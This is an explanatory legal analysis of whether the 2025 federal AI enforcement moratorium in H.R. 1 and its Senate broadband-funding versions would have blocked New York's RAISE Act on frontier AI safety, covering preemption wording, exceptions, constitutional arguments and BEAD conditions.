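# Whether the 2025 federal AI moratorium would have voided New York's RAISE Act

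## The two bills and what each side claimed in summer 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had put into that year's federal budget bill, H.R. 1. If the moratorium had become law, New York might have been unable to enforce the RAISE Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, so no court had to decide whether it would have blocked the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amendments changed it, but the debate that summer was about the text passed in June.

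Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress reserves a field for itself. Lawyers call this preemption, and it is "express" when a federal statute says outright what states may not do. Frazier and Thierer (2025) classify the House ban as express preemption in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Kevin Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas law school, Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and both supported the ban. The House text forbade states to enforce certain laws. Few people in 2025 distinguished this from voiding them, but a void law has no legal force at all, whereas a law covered by the ban would have stayed on the books and been unenforceable.

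Budget reconciliation is a Senate procedure for bills on spending, revenue and the debt limit. It limits debate, so a bill can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most contested bills need to get past a filibuster. That made it attractive to supporters of the moratorium, which might never have won 60 votes on its own. But under the Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose.

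The House version would have barred states and their localities, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with a list of exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on 14 May 2025, and the full House passed it on 22 May. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee published its own version, which tied the ban to federal broadband money. A week later both chambers of New York's legislature passed RAISE. The Senate then voted to strike the moratorium before passing the budget bill (Center for American Progress, 2025), and President Trump signed H.R. 1 without it on 4 July.

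RAISE was still months from becoming law at that point. The legislature did not deliver it to the governor until 9 December, according to the history in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), and it was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. If the House ban had survived, it would have been in force for months before New York could enforce any part of RAISE.

### The RAISE bill as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) places its duties on a "large developer", meaning a person or company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A smaller model also counts if it was made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.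 Knowledge distillation means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one of similar ability.

"Compute cost" covers only the final training run, priced at average published US cloud rates, so it excludes failed runs and experiments. A lab that distilled a single model for $6 million would have a frontier model but would not be a large developer. Accredited universities are exempt for their academic research, and anyone who buys the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model also takes on the duties attached to it.

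Only a handful of companies meet these tests. *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), by MultiState, which tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the likely ones. The bill's geographical reach is broad, because it applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState thought this would create a de facto national standard.

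Most of the duties refer back to "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition would probably not cover a fraud ring that stole $1 billion with a chatbot's help if people directed each step.

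During the Assembly debate, one member asked Alex Bores, the Manhattan Democrat who sponsored the bill there, about a plane crash that killed 87 people. Bores replied that the common law already handles liability after the fact, and that the bill was about the extreme cases that developers need to plan against and test for.

The planning goes into a written "safety and security protocol", which the developer must have in place before it deploys a frontier model. The protocol has to describe:

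- protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm;
- cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model;
- the tests for unreasonable risk, in detail, including whether the model could evade the control of its developer or user.

The protocol must also name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, it must show state officials a version with only the redactions that federal law requires. While the model is deployed and for five years afterward, the developer must keep records of its tests that are detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them. It must also review the protocol every year.

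MultiState called RAISE "primarily a transparency bill", which fairly describes most of its clauses, but two go further. One requires a large developer to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The other prohibits the developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk, which could keep a finished model off the market.

Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they learn of it or learn enough to reasonably believe it has happened. Reportable events include the theft or escape of a model's weights (its numerical parameters), the critical failure of a control, unauthorized use, and a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. Each counts only if it gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, or if critical harm has already occurred.

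The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first breach of these duties and up to $30 million for any later one, as well as a court order. The bill gives private individuals no right to sue. A company could owe millions for lacking a required protocol even if nobody had been harmed, and a catastrophe would not by itself trigger a fine.

MultiState reports that amendments removed whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside auditors from earlier drafts of the RAISE Act. Some accounts from June 2025 still mention an outside review, but the passed text does not contain one.

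### What people expected the ban to do to RAISE

On 12 May, two days before the House committee vote, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, by the RAISE Act's sponsors (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), warned of a ten-year "regulatory vacuum" in which states could not enact safeguards. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, carried the bill in the state Senate. The two named "our proposed RAISE Act" as an example of smart regulation. They did not analyze the federal text, but seem to have assumed that it would cover their bill. They also described a ban on enacting laws, whereas the House text barred enforcing them.

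Three days later, in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez' Joint Elected Letter Opposing the Federal Moratorium*, Gonzalez (2025) wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson on behalf of New York legislators. She claimed that the moratorium would strip states of the power to make laws even about their own governments' use of automated decision tools. She did not mention RAISE. City & State New York (2025) counted 56 signers, including Bores, but no Republicans and neither chamber's leader.

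The following week Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, was citing the federal threat as a reason to hurry. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* describes her and her colleagues pressing for a package of AI bills, including RAISE, before the session ended on 12 June. Passing the bills sooner would not have protected them from the House ban, which applied to enforcement and made no exception for laws already passed. But it could still put a finished bill on the governor's desk while Congress was arguing.

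In June, around the time RAISE passed, Hochul wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Charles Schumer, to oppose the House version of the ban. She said it undermined "the states' fundamental right and responsibility" to protect their citizens. Jon Campbell, a reporter for WNYC and Gothamist, quoted the letter in *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI*, published by WXXI News on 16 June. The quoted passage is about state authority in general, so it should not count as support for RAISE. Hochul had taken no position on the bill, and her spokesperson told Campbell only that she would review it.

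Campbell wrote that a congressional ban on state AI regulation could "effectively kill" RAISE before it could take effect. Ten days earlier, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had listed RAISE among the measures that both the House and Senate proposals would curb.

The moratorium's supporters expected much the same. Writing about the House version on 3 June, Frazier and Thierer asked readers to imagine New York enacting RAISE and Illinois passing a similar bill, as an example of the fragmentation a moratorium would avoid. The example only makes sense if the moratorium would cover RAISE. Thierer was a little more guarded about the later Senate version. In R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation*, he called RAISE and a Colorado law "prime examples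 of costly mandates that could be covered".

None of these people argued that the House ban would have left RAISE unaffected, although the bill's sponsors might have had some reason to play down the threat. They disagreed about whether blocking the bill would be a good thing. Their shared assumption could still be wrong, since RAISE's opponents had some reason to exaggerate the threat and hardly anyone on either side backed the assumption with a clause-by-clause reading.

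### The case for the moratorium

The moratorium's supporters most often argued that it would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. A company that sells software nationwide would have to track each new law, and the cost would be hardest on startups with no compliance department. At a House hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for a "timeout" so that Congress could discuss the matter, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation*.

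Frazier and Thierer also cited precedents. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. In the 1990s it limited state barriers to telecommunications and stopped discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, without creating a new federal regime to replace the state rules. They argued that a moratorium would work the same way, because consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law would still apply to AI. States could also continue to pass rules that did not single out AI.

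The second theme was competitiveness. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, presented the moratorium as necessary for American leadership in AI. Heather argued that the United States should not be like Europe. Even Haykel, whose paper criticizes the ban, accepted that preemption could in principle spare smaller firms high compliance costs and help American companies compete abroad.

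The argument about startups is weak when applied to RAISE, because the bill places no obligations on a company that has not spent $100 million training frontier models. Frazier and Thierer's example also relied on "regular external audits", which the New York bill no longer required when it passed.

The better argument against RAISE in particular is that frontier safety belongs in Washington. Ben Rossen, a lawyer for OpenAI, came closest to making it. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, quotes him as saying that some of the state bills regulate "fundamental national security questions" and that a patchwork of frontier rules would be "really damaging". (In the remarks quoted he called the moratorium "fascinating", which is some way short of an endorsement.)

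The subject matter supports him. Biological weapons and models that escape human control endanger the whole country, and a law covering any model operating in New York would in practice also set terms for users in Texas. If several states each enforced their own idea of "unreasonable risk", a developer with one national product would have to satisfy the strictest of them. It is less clear that the states were diverging much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared RAISE with frontier bills in California and Michigan and found that all three would make major developers publish safety and security protocols, though the details differed.

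### The case against it

"In many ways AI policy should be at the federal level," Bores told Campbell, but he said Washington had done nothing and states could experiment in the meantime. In their 12 May statement, he and Gounardes had argued that AI changes too quickly for anyone to declare it safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade.

Others said the same of state AI law generally. Tom Kemp, who ran California's privacy agency, told IAPP there was "nothing to fall back on" if the ban passed. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who had sponsored the state's AI law, doubted that Congress was close to having anything that would protect his constituents. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators wrote to Congress opposing the ban, according to *The RAISE Act*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which works on AI risk.

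Gonzalez's letter based its argument on harms that had already happened, citing a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of using a companion chatbot and a lawsuit over an insurer's use of an algorithm to deny claims. RAISE would not have applied to either case, and they are better evidence for the other state laws that the ban threatened.

The main question about RAISE is whether existing law is an adequate substitute. Frazier and Thierer were right that general law would have survived the moratorium. But most of the remedies they list, such as product defect suits and deceptive practices law, apply mostly after someone has been hurt or misled. RAISE mainly covers what a developer does beforehand: writing the protocol, running the tests, and holding back a model that is too dangerous. People who think a mass-casualty event is a real possibility will take little comfort in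 the right to sue afterwards, while those who think it remote will see costs with little benefit and prefer to wait for Congress.

### Why Tech:NYC opposed RAISE

A company could oppose RAISE without wanting Congress to block state AI laws. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, took roughly that position. Its president, Julie Samuels, told Campbell that the group was not opposed to state regulation, though it would prefer a national standard. She wanted rules for specific uses, such as AI in health care decisions, instead of RAISE's blanket approach to the model itself. She also feared that the bill would discourage AI development in New York.

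Other opponents were harsher. A coalition of industry groups wrote that the bill would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers". National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, called it "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $100 million threshold, unless the group feared that large developers would withhold their models from New York, leaving startups nothing to build on.

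The same article reports a common objection, that RAISE holds developers responsible for what third parties do with their tools. This is partly right, since the bill does call for developers to guard against misuse. But harm caused by another person counts as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

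In August, after the moratorium had failed, the sponsors answered the charge that RAISE was unworkable. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice. They argued that if these companies could live with those rules, they could live with RAISE. This is a decent reply to anyone who said that the largest companies could not comply. It is a weaker answer to Samuels's objection, which was about whether New York should regulate the model or the uses people make of it.

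## Whether the House ban covered the RAISE Act

The House ban is section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. It starts on page 278 of the version the House passed, in a section that gives the Commerce Department $500 million to buy commercial AI and replace old computer systems. Paragraph (1) bars states from enforcing certain laws, and paragraph (2), headed "rule of construction", lists the laws they can still enforce. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have remained enforceable only if it fell outside paragraph (1) or within paragraph (2).

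Many people quoted wording that differs from the text the House passed. The committee's draft barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, and Axios (2025) quoted that wording in mid-May, when it was current. The House changed it before the floor vote on 22 May. The passed text covers a state's own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, but only AI "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempts provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025) records the changes on interstate commerce and criminal penalties. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law journal article, still gives the committee's wording as the bill's.

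The Center for AI Safety made a different mistake in its newsletter on RAISE. It said the bill the House approved on 22 May covered any law that "restricts, governs or conditions" the design, deployment or use of AI systems, but those words are not in section 43201(c). Either wording would probably have covered RAISE, but the newsletter left out the limit to interstate commerce, the basis for one of New York's few arguments from the text.

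### Whether RAISE regulates AI models in interstate commerce

H.R. 1 defines an AI model as software that implements AI and uses computation, statistics or machine learning to turn inputs into outputs. The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act defines the term in nearly the same words, and its definition of AI closely follows the 2020 federal statute that H.R. 1 relies on. Any frontier model under RAISE would therefore be an AI model under the House ban.

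H.R. 1 does not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer thought the ban would at least cover state laws that set standards for AI design, performance, data handling or documentation, or that impose civil liability specifically on AI systems. RAISE does several of these things. Its prohibition on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm limits AI models in the ordinary sense.

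New York probably could not have avoided the ban by arguing that RAISE regulates companies rather than models, even though every duty falls on a "large developer". Paragraph (2) refers to documentation, tax and civil liability requirements "on" AI models. Software cannot keep records, pay taxes or be sued, so the phrase only makes sense if it includes requirements on the people who build or use the models.

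The ban's limit to interstate commerce offered New York a more promising argument. A chatbot sold across the country has plainly entered interstate commerce, but RAISE also covers some models that nobody outside the company can use. It counts a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, unless the use is for training, evaluation or complying with the law. A lab would therefore need a safety protocol before using an unreleased model to do its accounting. New York could have argued that such a model had not "entered into" interstate commerce, because the lab had never sold or licensed it to anyone.

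Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, raised a similar doubt about Congress's power in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). She gave the example of a Tennessee company making AI products for Tennessee schools, where it is hard to see an interstate element. New York's case would be harder to argue for a frontier lab, whose staff may use the model from several states, on computers in another, to make products it sells everywhere. A court could have ruled either way, and a win for New York would have preserved the RAISE Act only for models kept in-house. The ban would have applied once the developer released the model.

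RAISE's rule against deploying dangerous models also raises a timing problem, because it matters most before a release, when the model might not yet be in interstate commerce. On a very literal reading of the ban, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a model the day before its launch but not the day after. A judge would probably have resisted that result, since it would have let states keep new models off the market while the ban protected only those already on it.

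### Whether an exception would have saved it

Paragraph (2)(A) lets a state enforce a law that meets three conditions:

- its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing so that people can adopt AI more easily;
- it imposes no substantive requirement on AI (the text lists design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxes and fees, and adds any "other requirement"), unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems the same way;
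- it charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on costs and the same for comparable systems.

RAISE fails the first condition because its main purpose is to make developers guard against catastrophes, not to speed up deployment. Comparing its duties with the federal list shows that it also fails the second.

| Duty in RAISE as passed | Closest item on the federal list |
|---|---|
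| Write, publish, keep and annually review a safety and security protocol | Documentation |
| Keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Documentation |
| Put appropriate safeguards in place against critical harm | Design |
| Hold back a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Performance |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Documentation, or "other requirement" |
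| Make no false or misleading statements in required documents | "Other requirement" |
| Pay civil penalties for breaches | Civil liability |

Some of these matches are debatable. For example, "civil liability" might mean only damages paid to injured people, not penalties paid to the state. That reading would not help New York much, because the duties the penalties enforce would still be on the list, and "other requirement" covers most of what the named categories miss.

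Calling RAISE a transparency bill would not have exempted it either. Goodman noted that the House ban listed documentation among the requirements states could not impose, whereas an earlier moratorium proposal by Thierer would have let states require transparency. The exception for generally applicable laws also would not have covered RAISE, which applies only to frontier AI models.

New York's best argument from the exceptions depends on whether a law must meet all three conditions or only one. The official text joins them with "and", so a law must meet all three. But Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as if any one were enough, and so did MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis*, written for IAPP about the committee draft, also treated the absence of a fee or bond as a separate exemption. If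 that were right, RAISE would have escaped the ban, because it requires neither.

A free-standing exemption for any law without a fee would also have spared most other state AI laws, which the House can hardly have intended. Zweifel-Keegan expected the ban to block laws on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. MultiState likewise thought that comprehensive laws that place obligations on AI developers would "almost certainly" be prohibited. Both conclusions are hard to reconcile with such an exemption.

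The strict reading would leave the allowance for generally applicable laws with almost no effect, because a general consumer protection law is not primarily meant to help AI companies and so would fail the first condition. Supporters of the ban could reply that such a law does not "regulate" AI and therefore needs no exception. A court might also have fixed the drafting by exempting any law that either promotes AI or meets both of the other conditions, but RAISE would have failed that test too. RAISE would have been exempt only under the reading that makes the fee condition sufficient by itself.

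Paragraph (2)(B) is a separate exception for any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. RAISE has no criminal penalties, though its definition of critical harm mentions crimes to describe what a model might do. New York could perhaps have made failure to report an incident a misdemeanor and prosecuted developers for it, but the civil penalties would probably have remained blocked. Haykel similarly thought the House ban would exempt the criminal provision of a Virginia law on synthetic media but leave its civil provisions at risk.

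### How narrowly a court might have read the ban

Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it clearly said so. Frazier and Thierer accepted that this presumption might lead judges to limit the ban to laws directly about AI. They added that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a federal statute expressly preempts state law.

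Haykel considered another narrow reading, under which the ban would apply only if AI was in a bill's title or was its primary focus, but thought it conflicted with the plain meaning of the text. Neither reading would have helped RAISE much, because AI is in its title and is its only subject. The presumption would have been more useful in a dispute over an unreleased model, where the federal wording is unclear.

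Haykel's white paper rated the risk to 16 enacted state laws as "likely" for six, "possible" for eight and "unlikely" for two. The six at greatest risk all single out AI, and they include a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. One of the eight "possible" cases was New York's law on addictive social media feeds for children, which Gounardes had also sponsored. It was rated only "possible" because a feed algorithm, unlike a frontier model, might not count as AI under the federal definitions.

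Haykel did not rate RAISE because it was still a bill. The paper's one sentence on it groups it with California's vetoed SB 1047 and describes both as at risk because they impose design, documentation or performance requirements on frontier AI. Haykel cited an earlier print of RAISE, but the version that passed on 12 June still had requirements of this kind. The text of section 43201(c) supports the conclusion that RAISE was at risk, although Haykel did not analyze the bill clause by clause.

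### Why "void" is the wrong word

Haykel wrote throughout of state laws being "voided". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, explained more precisely in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could still pass AI laws but could not enforce them. She thought states were therefore unlikely to pass new ones. The summary does not mention RAISE, but its first example of laws at risk is those that "directly regulate the development and deployment of AI systems", which is a fair description of the New York bill.

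Under the House text, RAISE would have been a valid law if Hochul had signed it. When the ban expired, or if Congress repealed it early, New York could have begun enforcing RAISE without passing it again. Early repeal was plausible. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the ban in committee, hoped it would not need to last the full ten years, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025).

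The distinction between a void law and an unenforceable one might also have mattered for past conduct. Nobody can break a void law, but if a law is only temporarily unenforceable, a state might argue that companies still had to obey it and could be punished later. DLA Piper noted that the House text left unclear whether states could pursue violations committed during the ten-year ban once it ended. Time limits on lawsuits would probably have ruled out the older cases.

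In the meantime RAISE would have had very little force. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and the House text forbids such suits. Some other state laws let injured people sue, and for those it would have been unclear whether a private lawsuit counts as enforcement by a state. Developers could still have published protocols and reported incidents voluntarily. State officials could still have asked to see a less redacted protocol, but they could not have gone to court if the company refused.

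### A worked example with stolen model weights

Suppose H.R. 1 had become law with the House ban in it, and RAISE had later taken effect as passed. A large developer that sells access to a frontier model across the country learns that thieves have copied the model's weights and are offering them to a group trying to make a biological weapon. The theft is a safety incident under RAISE because it provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. RAISE requires the developer to tell the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours, but the developer tells neither.

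The attorney general learns of the theft months later and sues for $10 million, the maximum for a first violation. The developer admits that it missed the deadline but cites the federal ban as its defense. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) expected that companies could use the similarly worded Senate version in this way, and thought a court could then dismiss the state's claims.

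The defense would probably have succeeded under the House text as well. New York is trying to enforce its own law regulating an AI model sold in interstate commerce. The duty to report applies only to frontier AI, so it does not come from a generally applicable law. The penalty is civil, so the exception for criminal provisions does not apply. A report to the state is a form of documentation, or at least an "other requirement". The state could argue that reporting a theft concerns the company's conduct after a crime, not how the model works, but the law requires the report because of what the stolen model could do.

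The state would have a better chance if the facts were slightly different. If the developer had used the model only internally, New York could argue that the model had never entered interstate commerce. If the thieves had also taken customers' personal information, a general data breach law might have required a notice, and Frazier and Thierer thought such laws would survive the ban. But that notice would concern the customers' information and might not cover the weights.

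### The Tenth Amendment

The attorney general could also have argued that the ban was unconstitutional. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has interpreted it to bar "commandeering", so Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state to pass a law or refrain from passing one.

Bores questioned the proposal's legality in an interview as early as 12 May, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Considers 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Enforcement* (2025). Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argued at length that the ban had the same defect as the federal law at issue in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting. That law barred states from authorizing such betting but did not itself regulate bettors or bookmakers.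 The Court struck it down because it gave private parties no federal rights or duties and was simply an order to the states. According to the article, the AI ban likewise told states what they could not do and placed no rules on AI companies.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is an obvious difficulty for this argument, because it also forbids states to enforce certain laws and the Court in *Murphy* treated it as legitimate. Just Security answered that the airline provision belonged to a comprehensive federal scheme for the industry, whereas Congress had no such scheme for AI. Because of that scheme, the Court could read the provision as giving airlines a right to set their own fares and routes.

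In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, replied that no such scheme is necessary. He thought that broad preemption without federal standards would be a bad idea but within Congress's power. The Supreme Court had said in *Murphy* that a preemption clause's validity depends on whether it confers rights or imposes restrictions on private parties, not on how it is phrased. Riggs argued that an AI moratorium could meet this test by giving companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws. He added that the Court had never struck down an express preemption provision for lack of a robust enough federal scheme.

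Riggs also had to address the objection that if a moratorium blocked only new laws, people in different states would not share the same federal right. For example, California's older law could survive while Montana's identical new one did not. The House text mostly avoids this problem because it would have stopped states from enforcing both old and new laws.

Riggs is probably right that the words "no State" would not have been enough to invalidate the ban. The lack of any federal rules for AI is a more serious objection. Congress had passed a moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, but Goodman noted that some scholars doubt even that narrower ban would survive *Murphy*. The attorney general in the example would therefore have had a respectable constitutional argument, but could have lost. A cautious developer might have reported the theft anyway, because the $10 million claim could go ahead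 if the courts struck down the ban.

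## How the Senate's broadband versions changed the answer

The House ban had little chance of surviving in the Senate as written, because it conflicted with the Byrd Rule, which requires provisions to have a budgetary effect. A provision without one can still stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has such an effect. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, vets the bill in advance, and the majority usually deletes whatever she advises against. Overturning a formal ruling takes 60 votes.

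The ban's only connection to the budget was the $500 million beside it for the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found it implausible that the department needed a decade of preemption to spend that money. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to affect the budget substantially, and a ban on state AI laws had a much weaker claim to inclusion.

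Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee therefore attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend high-speed internet. *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), published by the law firm Covington on Inside Global Tech, describes the change as an attempt to get past the Byrd Rule. The committee added $500 million to BEAD, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding.

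### What the parliamentarian approved

The committee's first draft, dated 5 June, was close to a direct ban. TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints it in full. One clause denied BEAD money to states that did not comply with the moratorium, but under the moratorium itself, no state "may enforce" its AI laws for ten years. This applied whether or not a state received or sought BEAD funds, as the Center for American Progress noted, so New York could not have kept RAISE enforceable by turning the money down.

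The parliamentarian cleared a revised version over the weekend of 21–22 June, and the committee published it on 25 June. The revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limited it to states that were granted BEAD money after the bill became law. But it referred to money made available "under this section", which was the statute governing the whole program. Senators could not agree whether the condition covered $500 million or $42.45 billion.

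The parliamentarian then reopened her review. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) quotes Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the pause, calling this "unusual but wonderful". On 27 June she approved the provision again. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) cites a Senate Democrats' release saying the provision could stay in the bill if the conditions applied only to the new $500 million. The Senate published a rewritten text the same day.

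Under the rewrite, a state that accepted any of the $500 million could not enforce its AI laws during the pause. The pause began when the bill became law, not when the state took the money. For the first time, RAISE's enforceability depended partly on whether New York accepted the money.

### What New York had at stake

New York's existing BEAD allocation was $664,618,251.49, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces $664.6 Million to New York* (2023) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program. NTIA counted 149,369 homes and small businesses in the state without high-speed internet.

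New York's allocation is about 1.6 percent of the $42.45 billion. The committee set aside $25 million of the new $500 million to negotiate bulk purchasing agreements, leaving $475 million. If Commerce had divided that in the same proportions as before, New York would have received about $7.4 million, less than the maximum penalty for a company's first violation of RAISE. MultiState thought states might give up their part of $500 million to keep regulating AI, but called giving up their part of $42 billion "a much bigger ask".

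### How free the choice was

Cruz's committee said the choice was voluntary because the conditions would bind a state "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Cruz's office added that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this. Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* describes another argument supporters made, based on the bill's text. The pause applied to money that Commerce "obligated", or legally committed, after the bill became law, and Commerce had already obligated the original $42.45 billion.

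The 25 June text also amended BEAD's rules on deobligation, the withdrawal of money already committed to a state. It let Commerce deobligate "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, without limiting this to the new grants. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, read this to mean that a state that took a small part of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award.

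They also saw a risk for states that refused the new money. Commerce could deobligate a state's existing award for another reason, such as poor performance, and then attach the pause when it recommitted the money. Cantwell went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as an example. Commerce had committed $317 million to Utah, but Utah had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that the 25 June text would freeze the money until Utah certified that it was complying with the pause.

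The 27 June rewrite addressed most of these criticisms. A state that refused the new money would no longer have had to certify anything, and the pause would not have applied if Commerce withdrew old money and committed it again. The Center for American Progress, which had made many of the same criticisms, accepted in a 1 July update that the rewrite addressed nearly all of them.

But the rewrite did not protect the existing award of a state that took the extra money. Cruz's office effectively conceded this on 30 June when it said that a state could lose existing BEAD money only if it took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). This risk to existing awards was Bullock and Arnold's main point. It is also hard to reconcile with the parliamentarian's proviso, which suggests that the deobligation clause might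 have faced another challenge on the Senate floor.

Cantwell's remaining worry was about Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. States could not spend their BEAD money until his department approved their final plans, and she thought he could withhold approval until a state accepted the new grant. The rewritten text did not expressly give him that power. However, Lutnick had said publicly that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which does not fit an optional grant program. New York had some reason to worry because it had $664.6 million awaiting approval.

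New York could have challenged such pressure in court. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them join an expansion of the program. But BEAD is a far smaller part of any state's budget than Medicaid, so the precedent might not have helped much. If the grant really was optional, New York's Tenth Amendment argument would have been weaker than against the House ban, because Congress can generally attach conditions to money that states are free to refuse.

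### Whether companies could have enforced the pause

If Commerce alone could enforce the pause, New York might have taken the money, enforced RAISE and hoped that the department would overlook it. Some commentators thought enforcement would be up to the secretary. Bullock and Arnold disagreed, saying that private companies could "probably" enforce the pause themselves. The text flatly prohibited states from enforcing AI laws and did not make the loss of funding the only remedy. Courts had let airlines sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, notably in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992).

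A developer could have asked a federal court to declare RAISE unenforceable before New York sued, or waited to be sued and raised the pause as a defense. In their memo on the Byrd Rule, Arnold and Bullock argued that these options created a second procedural problem. A promise not to enforce AI laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for outside companies to go to court is hard to describe as a necessary condition. Arnold and Bullock suggested adding a sentence that made the loss of the new money the only penalty, but the 29 June text still had no such sentence.

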